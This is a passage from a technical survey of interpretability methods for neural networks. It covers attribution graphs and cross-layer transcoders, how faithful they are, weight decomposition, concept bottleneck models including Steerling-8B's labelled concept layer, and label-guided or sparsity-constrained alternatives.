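4. They draw an arrow for each contribution, equal to the strength of the source multiplied by a fixed weight.
5. They remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. They then group similar features by hand.

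The result reproduces the original activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Adding back the remainder would guarantee this even for a very bad CLT, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. One computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The others estimate how large the sum is, and together the paths favour 95.

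### How much the graph captures

A harder test replaces every MLP's output with the CLT's estimate, without adding back the remainder. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token then matched the original model's 50 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

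Other groups have since built attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a narrow set of task prompts and can't be compared with Anthropic's.

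Remainder nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters in a graph of why the 18-layer model output "telephone" at the end of a sentence about interviews with patent examiners. With a CLT, they could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39 per cent began at remainder nodes. With single-layer transcoders, they could trace back only 37 per cent. The two methods scored almost the same on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly explained: 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the single-layer transcoders.

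The remainder can also hide the whole explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were remainders, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Freezing attention also leaves out of the graph information that acts through the attention weights. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

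By default, the graphs also omit inactive features. This matters when the model gives an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test its explanations on the original model. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". This disrupted the path for the final digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, and the same reasoning predicts 92.

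Lamsiyah and colleagues propose treating an intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a mechanism. Stronger evidence would also include tests of alternative pathways.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention is frozen, an intervention will almost certainly confirm a direct arrow between two features, because it uses the same fixed weights from which they calculated the arrow. Only the indirect effects further along can really prove the graph wrong. The researchers also usually tried interventions at a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

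Their broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. They also disturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. Larger CLTs match the original model's tokens more often but did slightly worse on this test.

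The graphs therefore seem useful for forming hypotheses about the main steps in a computation, but unreliable for predicting the effects a change will have many layers later.

### Getting the same answer by another route

A sparse layer can imitate an MLP accurately and still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It needs two neurons per number:

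|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected p and produced the whole answer by itself. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it takes one active feature instead of three, even though the network itself treats p like any other input.

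The error shows up when the input changes slightly. Raising the first number in p changes only the first output in the original network, but it changes all three outputs through the transcoder's special feature. To fix this, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for such differences. The Jacobian is the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty can be estimated with little compute by comparing the two layers' responses along random directions.

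In the toy model this removed the memorised case, though some of the other features were still slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can sometimes satisfy the penalty with barely active features that have very large weights. He adds that superposition may blur a real model's Jacobian so much that a perfect match would be undesirable.

The problem may be smaller in practice. Language models memorise some texts, so a feature for a memorised text is correct. Olah also argues that a transcoder has little room to diverge, because it has to match the model's true state after every step.

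CLTs have more room to depart from the model's computation, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a much later one. Suppose a model uses A to compute B in one layer, then uses B to compute C in the next. A CLT can instead learn features that produce both B and C from A, so that B appears to play no part in C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this shortcut in a toy model of Boolean logic and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it.

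Anthropic's penalty shows why, because it depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes to. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. The evidence from real language models is weaker. The same paper reports that CLTs and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so at least one of them is misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

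*Circuit Tracing* itself acknowledges the risk. In the capital-cities example, the single-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, but the CLT's graph did not show this.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against sparse layers built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders reproduced MLP outputs more accurately than one neuron-based version and less accurately than another. But replacing the MLPs with transcoders changed the model's next-token probabilities substantially more than replacing them with any neuron-based version. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but they made the neurons sparse simply by setting weak ones to zero, which may explain the difference.

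### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders are usually much wider than the MLPs they imitate, so they can compute things the original could not. Weight decomposition avoids this by dividing up the model's own weights. The best-supported version is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training aims for pieces where each input needs only a few, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. It tests both random combinations and adversarial ones, which are optimized to change the output as much as possible.

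The phrase "in any combination" is meant to rule out memorisation. Otherwise, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text and reproduce every output without explaining how the model works. That solution fails under VPD's rule because pieces made for other texts would spoil the output whenever they were left in.

The decomposition of the small model used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each position. Giving VPD up to eight times more pieces hardly changed the number it used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss of performance, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective. VPD's resistance to the adversary was also limited. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful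 combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete resistance may be too strict a demand, but that much more resistance is achievable.

It is not clear that VPD will work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to a single weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B and had a language model pick the odd one out from five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Their own method, which ties each piece of a matrix to a feature in the model's activations, scored 62 per cent and also ran on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. But it omits VPD's main safeguard against memorised solutions, the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because adding that requirement had mixed or negative effects in tests. They also show that a transcoder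 is mathematically a special case of their weight decomposition, so dividing up weights does not by itself guarantee a more faithful account than imitating a layer.

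## The case for building a concept layer in during training

SAEs, transcoders and weight decompositions all start from a trained model, so researchers must work out how it divides up its task. Developers can instead decide part of that division in advance by building in a concept layer. In the simplest version, the concept bottleneck model, this layer passes only concepts to the layers after it.

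### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a radiologist who works with a program that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. An ordinary network goes straight from pixels to a grade. A concept bottleneck model first estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. If x is the image, one function g produces the concept estimates ĉ, and a second function f produces the prediction ŷ:

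ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build a concept layer into an ordinary network, a developer resizes one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and adds a loss that ties each neuron to its concept. Researchers had already used the general idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems.

Training involves two losses. The task loss L_Y compares the prediction with the true answer y, and the concept loss L_C compares the estimates with the true concepts c, which people have recorded for every training image. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

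- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. The function f doesn't encounter g's estimates until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The concept estimates can then shift in whatever way helps the prediction.

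The number λ sets how closely the estimates must match their labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

The tests used 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | What f learns from | X-ray grading error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
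|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Estimated concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Estimated concepts, which adjust to the task | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept layer did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, only the joint model came close to matching it. But the freedom that helps joint training also allows leakage, in which the concept estimates can carry extra information about the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists separate training of the two stages and strict yes-or-no concepts among the proposed remedies.

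Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts make a model less dependent on accidental patterns. They placed each bird species on its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the concept models between 48 and 50 per cent. The background is less useful for predicting an attribute such as a black wing than for predicting the species, because the attribute occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

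### Correcting a concept

Because the prediction depends only on the concept estimates, a user can correct an estimate and see how the prediction changes. If the model estimates that a bone spur is present, but the radiologist recognises it as a flaw in the image, she can change that estimate and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing estimates with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

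Such a correction changes the model's estimate of a concept but does not imply anything about cause and effect in the patient. Swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it, and a more accurate estimate of swelling would still improve the prediction.

How much the corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model did best with all ten concepts corrected, because its f had been trained on true concepts. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the other two. In a joint model with λ set too low, the concept estimates had drifted away from their labels, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

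A model's accuracy before correction did not reliably predict how much corrections would help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network they had used for f with a single linear layer, the model estimated concepts and grades about as accurately as before, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

The bird results are weaker evidence because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels. For example, they recorded black wings for every crow if most crows in the data had them. The simulated corrections therefore assume that all birds of a species look alike and that experts never make mistakes. These labels would also let a network take a shortcut by recognising the species first and then reporting that species' attributes, which is the reverse of the intended order.

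### From classifiers to language models

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee X-ray, but the next word in a text can depend on almost any concept. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct path from the input to the prediction to make up for missing concepts. But that path may also carry information about the listed concepts, in which case changing a concept's value doesn't change all the information about it that the model uses.

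Concept bottleneck generative models, introduced by Ismail and others, have an unlabelled channel for information that the labelled concepts don't cover. To keep the two separate, an extra loss pushes them towards right angles. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same design in a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. Its loss is the sum of three terms: the error in filling the gaps, the squared error in the concept values, and the similarity between the labelled and unlabelled parts. CB-LLM (Sun and others, 2025) applied concept bottlenecks to text and used ChatGPT to define the concepts for each collection. For news articles, these included world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues think such concept sets have good labels but are far too narrow to supervise a model that trains on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific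 writing.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs needed concept labels for all of Steerling-8B's training text, far more than people could write, so it built an annotation system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

In the first stage, Madsen and colleagues sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, each about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 then gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags describing its subject, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game received "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

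The second stage turns tags into concepts. The researchers converted each tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that the language model labelled incoherent. The model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. Adding short fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment brought the total to 33,732 concepts. About 38 per cent of them concern science, which reflects the text Atlas sampled.

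In the third stage, the researchers trained a small annotator model on 2.3 million of the chunks and ran it over the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks, or more than a trillion tokens.

Steerling-8B therefore receives labels from a model that imitates another model's tags, and some quality is lost in the imitation. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts from 1 to 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. Concepts that came directly from a chunk's own tags averaged 3.50, while those that the annotator assigned to unseen chunks averaged 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher. The concept names seem to be better than the assignments, since people in a separate blind test rated the names at least as highly as names written by other people.

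### Inside Steerling-8B

Most language models predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, trained to fill in a random share of tokens that have been hidden. To write text, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is complete. Within a block, attention runs in both directions. The concept layer doesn't depend on this design, and Guide Labs has also trained next-token models with one.

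The concept layer sits between the last of the 32 transformer layers and the output layer. For each position the transformer produces an activation h of 4,096 numbers, and two small networks, called heads, read it. The labelled head gives each of the 33,732 Atlas concepts a strength a_i between 0 and 1. The discovered head does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels, with strengths b_j. Each concept also has a learned vector, K_i or U_j. The layer multiplies the vectors by their strengths, adds them up, and calculates what is missing:

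k = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + …

u = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + …

ε = h − k − u

The output layer receives the sum k + u + ε, where ε is the remainder.

Suppose h is the two-dimensional vector (3, 1). A labelled concept "contract law" has the vector (2, 0) and strength 0.9, and a discovered concept has the vector (1, 1) and strength 0.7. Then k = (1.8, 0), u = (0.7, 0.7), and the remainder is (0.5, 0.3).

The three parts add up to (3, 1) again by definition, so the formula alone doesn't constrain the model. An earlier, stricter design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passed only k + u to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through a concept. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder in Steerling-8B because removing it clearly harmed a smaller test model. With the remainder kept, the concept layer's influence has to come from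 training.

To save parameters, the model builds the vectors for all its discovered concepts from 256 shared vectors. This takes about a fifteenth of the roughly 414 million parameters needed to store a separate vector for each concept. But it also limits the discovered part to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the labelled part or the remainder has to represent the rest. The test model relied more on its remainder after this change.

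### Four losses

The language-modelling loss is the average error on the set M of masked positions:

L_LM = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(x_i | visible text)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the hidden token x_i. The model calculates p from k + u + ε, so this loss trains the concept layer as part of the computation that produces the output.

The concept loss ties the labelled strengths to the Atlas labels. Atlas gives labels to whole chunks, without indicating which tokens express a concept, so the loss first combines the strengths across a chunk. For concept c, with strength a_{c,t} at masked token t, the combined value is

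A_c = 1 − (1 − a_{c,1})(1 − a_{c,2})(1 − a_{c,3})…

If the strengths were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept appears at least once, which is why Madsen and colleagues call it OR-aggregation. Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The loss then compares A_c with the label y_c, which is 1 if Atlas assigned the concept and 0 if it did not, and averages over all n labelled concepts:

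L_concept = −(1/n) Σ [y_c log A_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − A_c)]

The model can satisfy this loss with one confident token or with a faint signal at every token, since a strength of 0.03 at each of 100 masked tokens gives a combined value of about 0.95. The loss therefore doesn't force the model to locate a concept within a chunk. It also treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, although Ismail and colleagues describe unlabelled concepts as "unknown" and not negative. As a result, it penalises the model for detecting a concept that the annotator overlooked.

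Steerling-8B's concept loss on unseen text is 0.002, but this is little evidence of how well the model detects concepts. The loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In Atlas's test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also score about 0.002.

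The reconstruction loss trains the discovered head on whatever the labels leave over. Let k* be the sum of the vectors K_i for the concepts that Atlas assigned. The target for the discovered part is u* = h − k*, and the loss is the average squared distance from it:

L_rec = (1/|M|) Σ ‖u − u*‖²

In the example, if Atlas assigned "contract law" to the chunk, k* is (2, 0) and the target is (1, 1). The discovered part was (0.7, 0.7), so the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A perfect discovered part would shrink the remainder to (0.2, 0), which would remain because the labelled head gave a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

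The independence loss discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the labelled ones already express. Let P be a table with one row for each masked position, holding k minus its average, and let Q be the same for u. Then

L_indep = ‖QᵀP‖² / (d²(|M| − 1))

where d is 4,096 and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of QᵀP measures how far one coordinate of u rises and falls with one coordinate of k. The loss is zero when no such pair varies together, but it can miss relationships that aren't linear.

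The full loss is the equally weighted sum of all four losses. However, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the discovered head, not the transformer. In this respect, the model learns its discovered concepts much as an SAE learns its features, by fitting activations that other losses have shaped. The labelled concepts differ because the concept loss also updates the transformer that produces the activations.

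### Moving from labels to predictions

Early in training, the concept heads' estimates are nearly useless. If the output layer had to rely on them, the language-modelling loss could also cause leakage in the labelled strengths. Steerling-8B's training addresses both problems with teacher forcing, which sometimes gives the output layer the correct value instead of the model's estimate. The correct value is k* for the labelled part and u* for the discovered part.

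Independent training, as Koh and colleagues define it, would use the correct values for the labelled concepts at every step. Madsen and colleagues were concerned that this would leave a language model unprepared for use, when no labels are available. They started by using the correct values every time and gradually reduced this to half the time. They reached half midway through pretraining for the labelled concepts and at the end for the discovered ones.

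The choice of half came from an experiment on a smaller model. Reducing the share to zero during pretraining did not affect language performance, but it made the concepts fit their names less well. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens each concept promotes fit the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the share was kept to at least half, and stalled near 2.6 without that minimum.

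Teacher forcing has a drawback too, because it can give the output layer information that the model won't have in use. Atlas assigned its labels after reading the complete text, including the words that training later hides, so a correct label can reveal something about a hidden word.

Madsen and colleagues then removed this support during mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens of training. They lowered the share of correct values supplied for the labelled concepts to zero and supplied none for the discovered concepts, so by the end the model computed every concept strength itself. They also made three other changes to the concept layer at this stage and added short phases that taught the model to respond to steering.

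Their first change was to raise the dropout rate on the remainder from 10 to 30 per cent. Dropout randomly sets parts of the remainder to zero throughout training so that the model can't depend on it.

Each token now uses only its 32 strongest labelled concepts and its 128 strongest discovered ones, so an explanation of one token lists at most 160 of the roughly 135,000 concepts, plus the remainder.

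The last change addressed an overlap between the labelled and discovered parts that had begun late in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute the overlap to the combination of reduced teacher forcing and a schedule that by then was hiding most of the text. They split the independence loss into two halves, one that separates the discovered part from the labelled part and one that separates the remainder from it. The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training, then rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions, although the same losses still applied. They are unsure why, but suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary documents.

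### The argument from training

Madsen and colleagues trace the weaknesses of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for predicting well. Nothing in this training makes the model organise its activations into units that people can understand, so a probe or an SAE has to assume such a structure. On this view, a better SAE would not solve the problem because it would leave the model unchanged, and developers should instead decide which explanations a model must support and train it to meet the conditions those explanations require.

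The argument is most convincing when it explains the purpose of each part of Steerling-8B. The labels give concepts a meaning before the model is trained, so nobody has to guess it afterwards. The concept layer puts those concepts on the path to the output, so we can calculate how much each one adds to a logit. The additional losses and the dropout keep the model from relying on the remainder alone.

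Masking also helps explain how much a word in the prompt affected the output. To measure this, a researcher has to compare the output with and without the word. An ordinary model isn't trained on text with gaps, so its output may change more because the input is unusual than because the word is missing. Steerling-8B is trained on masked text throughout, and has learned to treat masked positions as missing information.

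Proponents also argue that fixed concepts make explanations comparable. Many networks can predict equally well while working differently inside, and even a single network's activations can be split into features in endless ways. The main objection to SAEs in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) is that no ground truth favours one split over another. If the concepts are fixed before training, two runs will produce explanations in the same vocabulary even though their parameters differ.

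But this holds only for the labelled concepts, which make up a quarter of the total. Researchers have to name the discovered concepts after training, by looking at the tokens each one promotes. Guide Labs found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for typing errors. People value SAEs for unexpected findings like these, and as with SAE features, nobody fixed the concepts' meanings in advance.

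Koh and colleagues provide some direct evidence for training concepts in. They compared their concept layers with linear probes fitted to their ordinary networks. On the x-rays, the probes' average error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the concept layers. On the birds, the probes got 9 per cent of attributes wrong, against 3 per cent. They add that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change a model's representation of one concept alone. This is a good reason to train in concepts that a developer already knows are important. It doesn't show that ordinary networks lack meaningful units of their own, since a probe for bone spurs would not find them.

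Training can produce this structure without guaranteeing it, because the structure can help with prediction. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found suggests this. The argument is therefore weakest if it concludes from the lack of a guarantee that the structure is absent. Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle. The lack of a guarantee matters most when an explanation has to be dependable and researchers can't test each feature individually.

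Building in a concept layer during training doesn't make the whole model understandable either, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The concept layer contains about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and nearly all the rest belong to the transformer that produces h, which determines which concepts are active. Ismail and colleagues can estimate which words in the prompt raised a concept's strength, but the steps between those words and the concept are as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

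## Labels added after training, and sparse features trained in without labels

Steerling-8B's labelled concepts differ from SAE features because labels fixed their meanings in advance and because the transformer learned them during its own training. If they turn out to be cleaner than SAE features, either difference could be the reason. Two kinds of method help to separate the effects of these differences. One kind adds labels to an SAE but leaves the finished model unchanged. The other constrains a model during training so that its parts become simpler, without concept labels.

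### Reserving SAE features for named concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, then added labels to an SAE on that model. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer. The SAE had 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved ones, called slots, one for each kind of fact. For a question about someone's university, the university slot should be the most active of the six.

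The language model stayed frozen throughout. The SAE first learned to reconstruct activations in the usual way, and then trained further with three additional losses:

- The alignment loss rewards the SAE for making the right slot the most active.
- The orthogonality loss penalises slots and ordinary features that rise and fall together, to keep a slot's concept from also ending up elsewhere.
- The value loss trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the strength of the right slot alone.

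The value loss is a strange choice for a method meant to produce clean concepts, because it deliberately introduces leakage. The slot's label means only that the question is about a university, but the loss trains the slot's strength to encode which university.

To test control, the researchers added one slot's direction to the activation while the model answered a question about a different fact. In one successful swap, the model answered a question about a birth date with the name of that person's university. The results depended heavily on the layer:

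| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot most active, familiar wordings | 23.8% | 100% |
| Right slot most active, new wordings | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Successful swaps | 4.0% | 84.7% |

Guessing would pick the right slot 16.7 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a swap success rate of 94.8 per cent, but its detailed results give 84.7 per cent. The labels and losses were the same at both layers, so the difference must come from the model. Labels can help an SAE isolate a concept only if the activations already express it.

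An ordinary SAE spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features at every layer, while AlignSAE's count fell to about one feature per concept from the middle layers onwards. The comparison is uneven because Yang and colleagues counted only AlignSAE's six slots, so its count could not exceed six, no matter how much of the concept its 10,000 ordinary features still carried.

Removing one loss at a time gives better evidence. It shows that a slot can identify the question without giving control, or give control without identifying the question. Without the orthogonality loss, the right slot was still the most active for 69 per cent of newly worded questions, but only 4.6 per cent of swaps worked. Without the value loss, the slots identified the question no better than chance, yet 72 per cent of swaps worked when the researchers pushed 50 times harder.

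Control also nearly disappeared on a harder task with 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor?" The slots identified both relations every time, but at most 7.9 per cent of swaps succeeded, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the neat match between concepts and slots comes from their training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 represents them.

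### Guided SAEs

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a simpler loss on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Their guided SAE limits feature strengths to between 0 and 1 and reserves one feature for each concept. It adds a concept loss to the usual reconstruction loss. This concept loss has the same form as Steerling-8B's, but it applies to each token separately and updates only the SAE. When a label covers a whole passage, every token in the passage receives it, so the harmless words in a toxic passage are also labeled toxic. The researchers expect this error to average out over many passages.

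They tested 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. To measure how well an SAE isolates a concept, they devised a score with three parts:

- a is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept.
- L = 2(a − a′), where a′ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature once the first is gone.
- G is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using more features alongside the best one.

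The score is a × (L + G)/2. It reaches 1 only if one feature detects the concept perfectly and every other feature does no better than guessing.

The average score rose from 0.27 for an ordinary SAE to 0.52 for the guided one, and the best single feature's accuracy rose from 70 to 86 per cent. The ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match one guided feature, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as usernames and telephone numbers.

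However, the guided SAE's average L was only 0.29. Without the guided feature, the best remaining feature still identified the concept correctly about 71 per cent of the time, as often as the ordinary SAE's best feature. The labels produced a cleaner feature for each concept but did not remove the concept from the other features.

The ordinary SAE was also a fairly weak baseline. Both SAEs used 2,048 of their 24,576 features for each token, while Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300. Allowing so many features at once weakens the training pressure to represent a concept in a single feature.

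Härle and colleagues tested when to add the labels, but only within the SAE's own training. Adding them to an SAE that had already learned to reconstruct gave higher scores than using them from the start: 0.46 instead of 0.37 for Shakespearean style, 0.49 instead of 0.42 for toxicity, and 0.33 instead of 0.24 for private information. It also made the reconstructions less accurate. Llama was already trained in both cases, so the experiment did not test training the labels into the model itself.

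More detailed labels seem to help further. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies image models, trained each reserved feature on both whether and where a concept appears. With facial concepts, the reconstruction error was 1.4 to 1.5 times higher in the background than in the face. A comparison method trained only on whether a concept appears reconstructed both regions about equally well, so its concepts also carried information about the background.

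### Concept bottlenecks made from SAE features

Researchers can also name an SAE's features after training and build a classifier that uses only the named concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, did this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. A language model named each SAE feature from the images that activated it most and filtered out unsuitable names. The researchers then rewrote each image's activation as a sparse sum of CLIP's vectors for the names, discarded the remainder, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Its average accuracy across 11 image collections was 86.97 per cent, compared with 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier on the full activations and 85.72 per cent for LaBo, an earlier bottleneck with concepts proposed by a language model. Discarding the remainder therefore lowered accuracy only slightly.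 But because the classifier uses the vectors for the names rather than the SAE's own directions, its accuracy is not evidence that the names describe the SAE's features correctly.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, treat each name as only a hypothesis about its feature. They have a language model label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and train a new concept layer on those labels. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start from an existing classifier and keep only the SAE features that help reproduce its decisions. The resulting classifier stays close to the original's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier bottlenecks built without labels. In all these methods, the new classifier depends on its concepts, but the underlying model is unchanged.

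Few SAE features may be worth keeping. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored 65,536 SAE features from CLIP on how well a concept name fitted them and how well they steered an attached language model towards that name. They found that 18.84 per cent scored above average on both. We would expect about 17 per cent if the two scores were unrelated, so features that fitted their names well were hardly more likely than others to steer well. The SAE also lacked 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists related to its training images. Removing weak features and adding labelled ones raised interpretability by 32.1 per cent and steerability by 14.5 per cent, although deleting the lowest scorers would by itself raise the average.

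### Sparsity as a condition of training

In 2023, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced codebook features, an early attempt to make a model compute with sparse units without labelling them. They fine-tuned networks to replace activations with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. Each vector is either in the sum or not, so its strength can't carry extra information. Transformers with up to 410 million parameters performed only modestly worse, and activating particular vectors changed the topic of the text they generated. The method discards the rest of the original activation, so the model has to use these features at those points, but the method doesn't require each feature to have a single meaning.

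OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers limit the connections between units instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing only one in four to be nonzero.

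With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread a concept across many of them. Anthropic had earlier tried limiting how many neurons could be active, but the neurons were still polysemantic (they responded to unrelated things). Gao and colleagues found that with sparse weights, more units could be active at once before their features became polysemantic.

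For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while everything outside it was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' nodes from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks those circuits perform.

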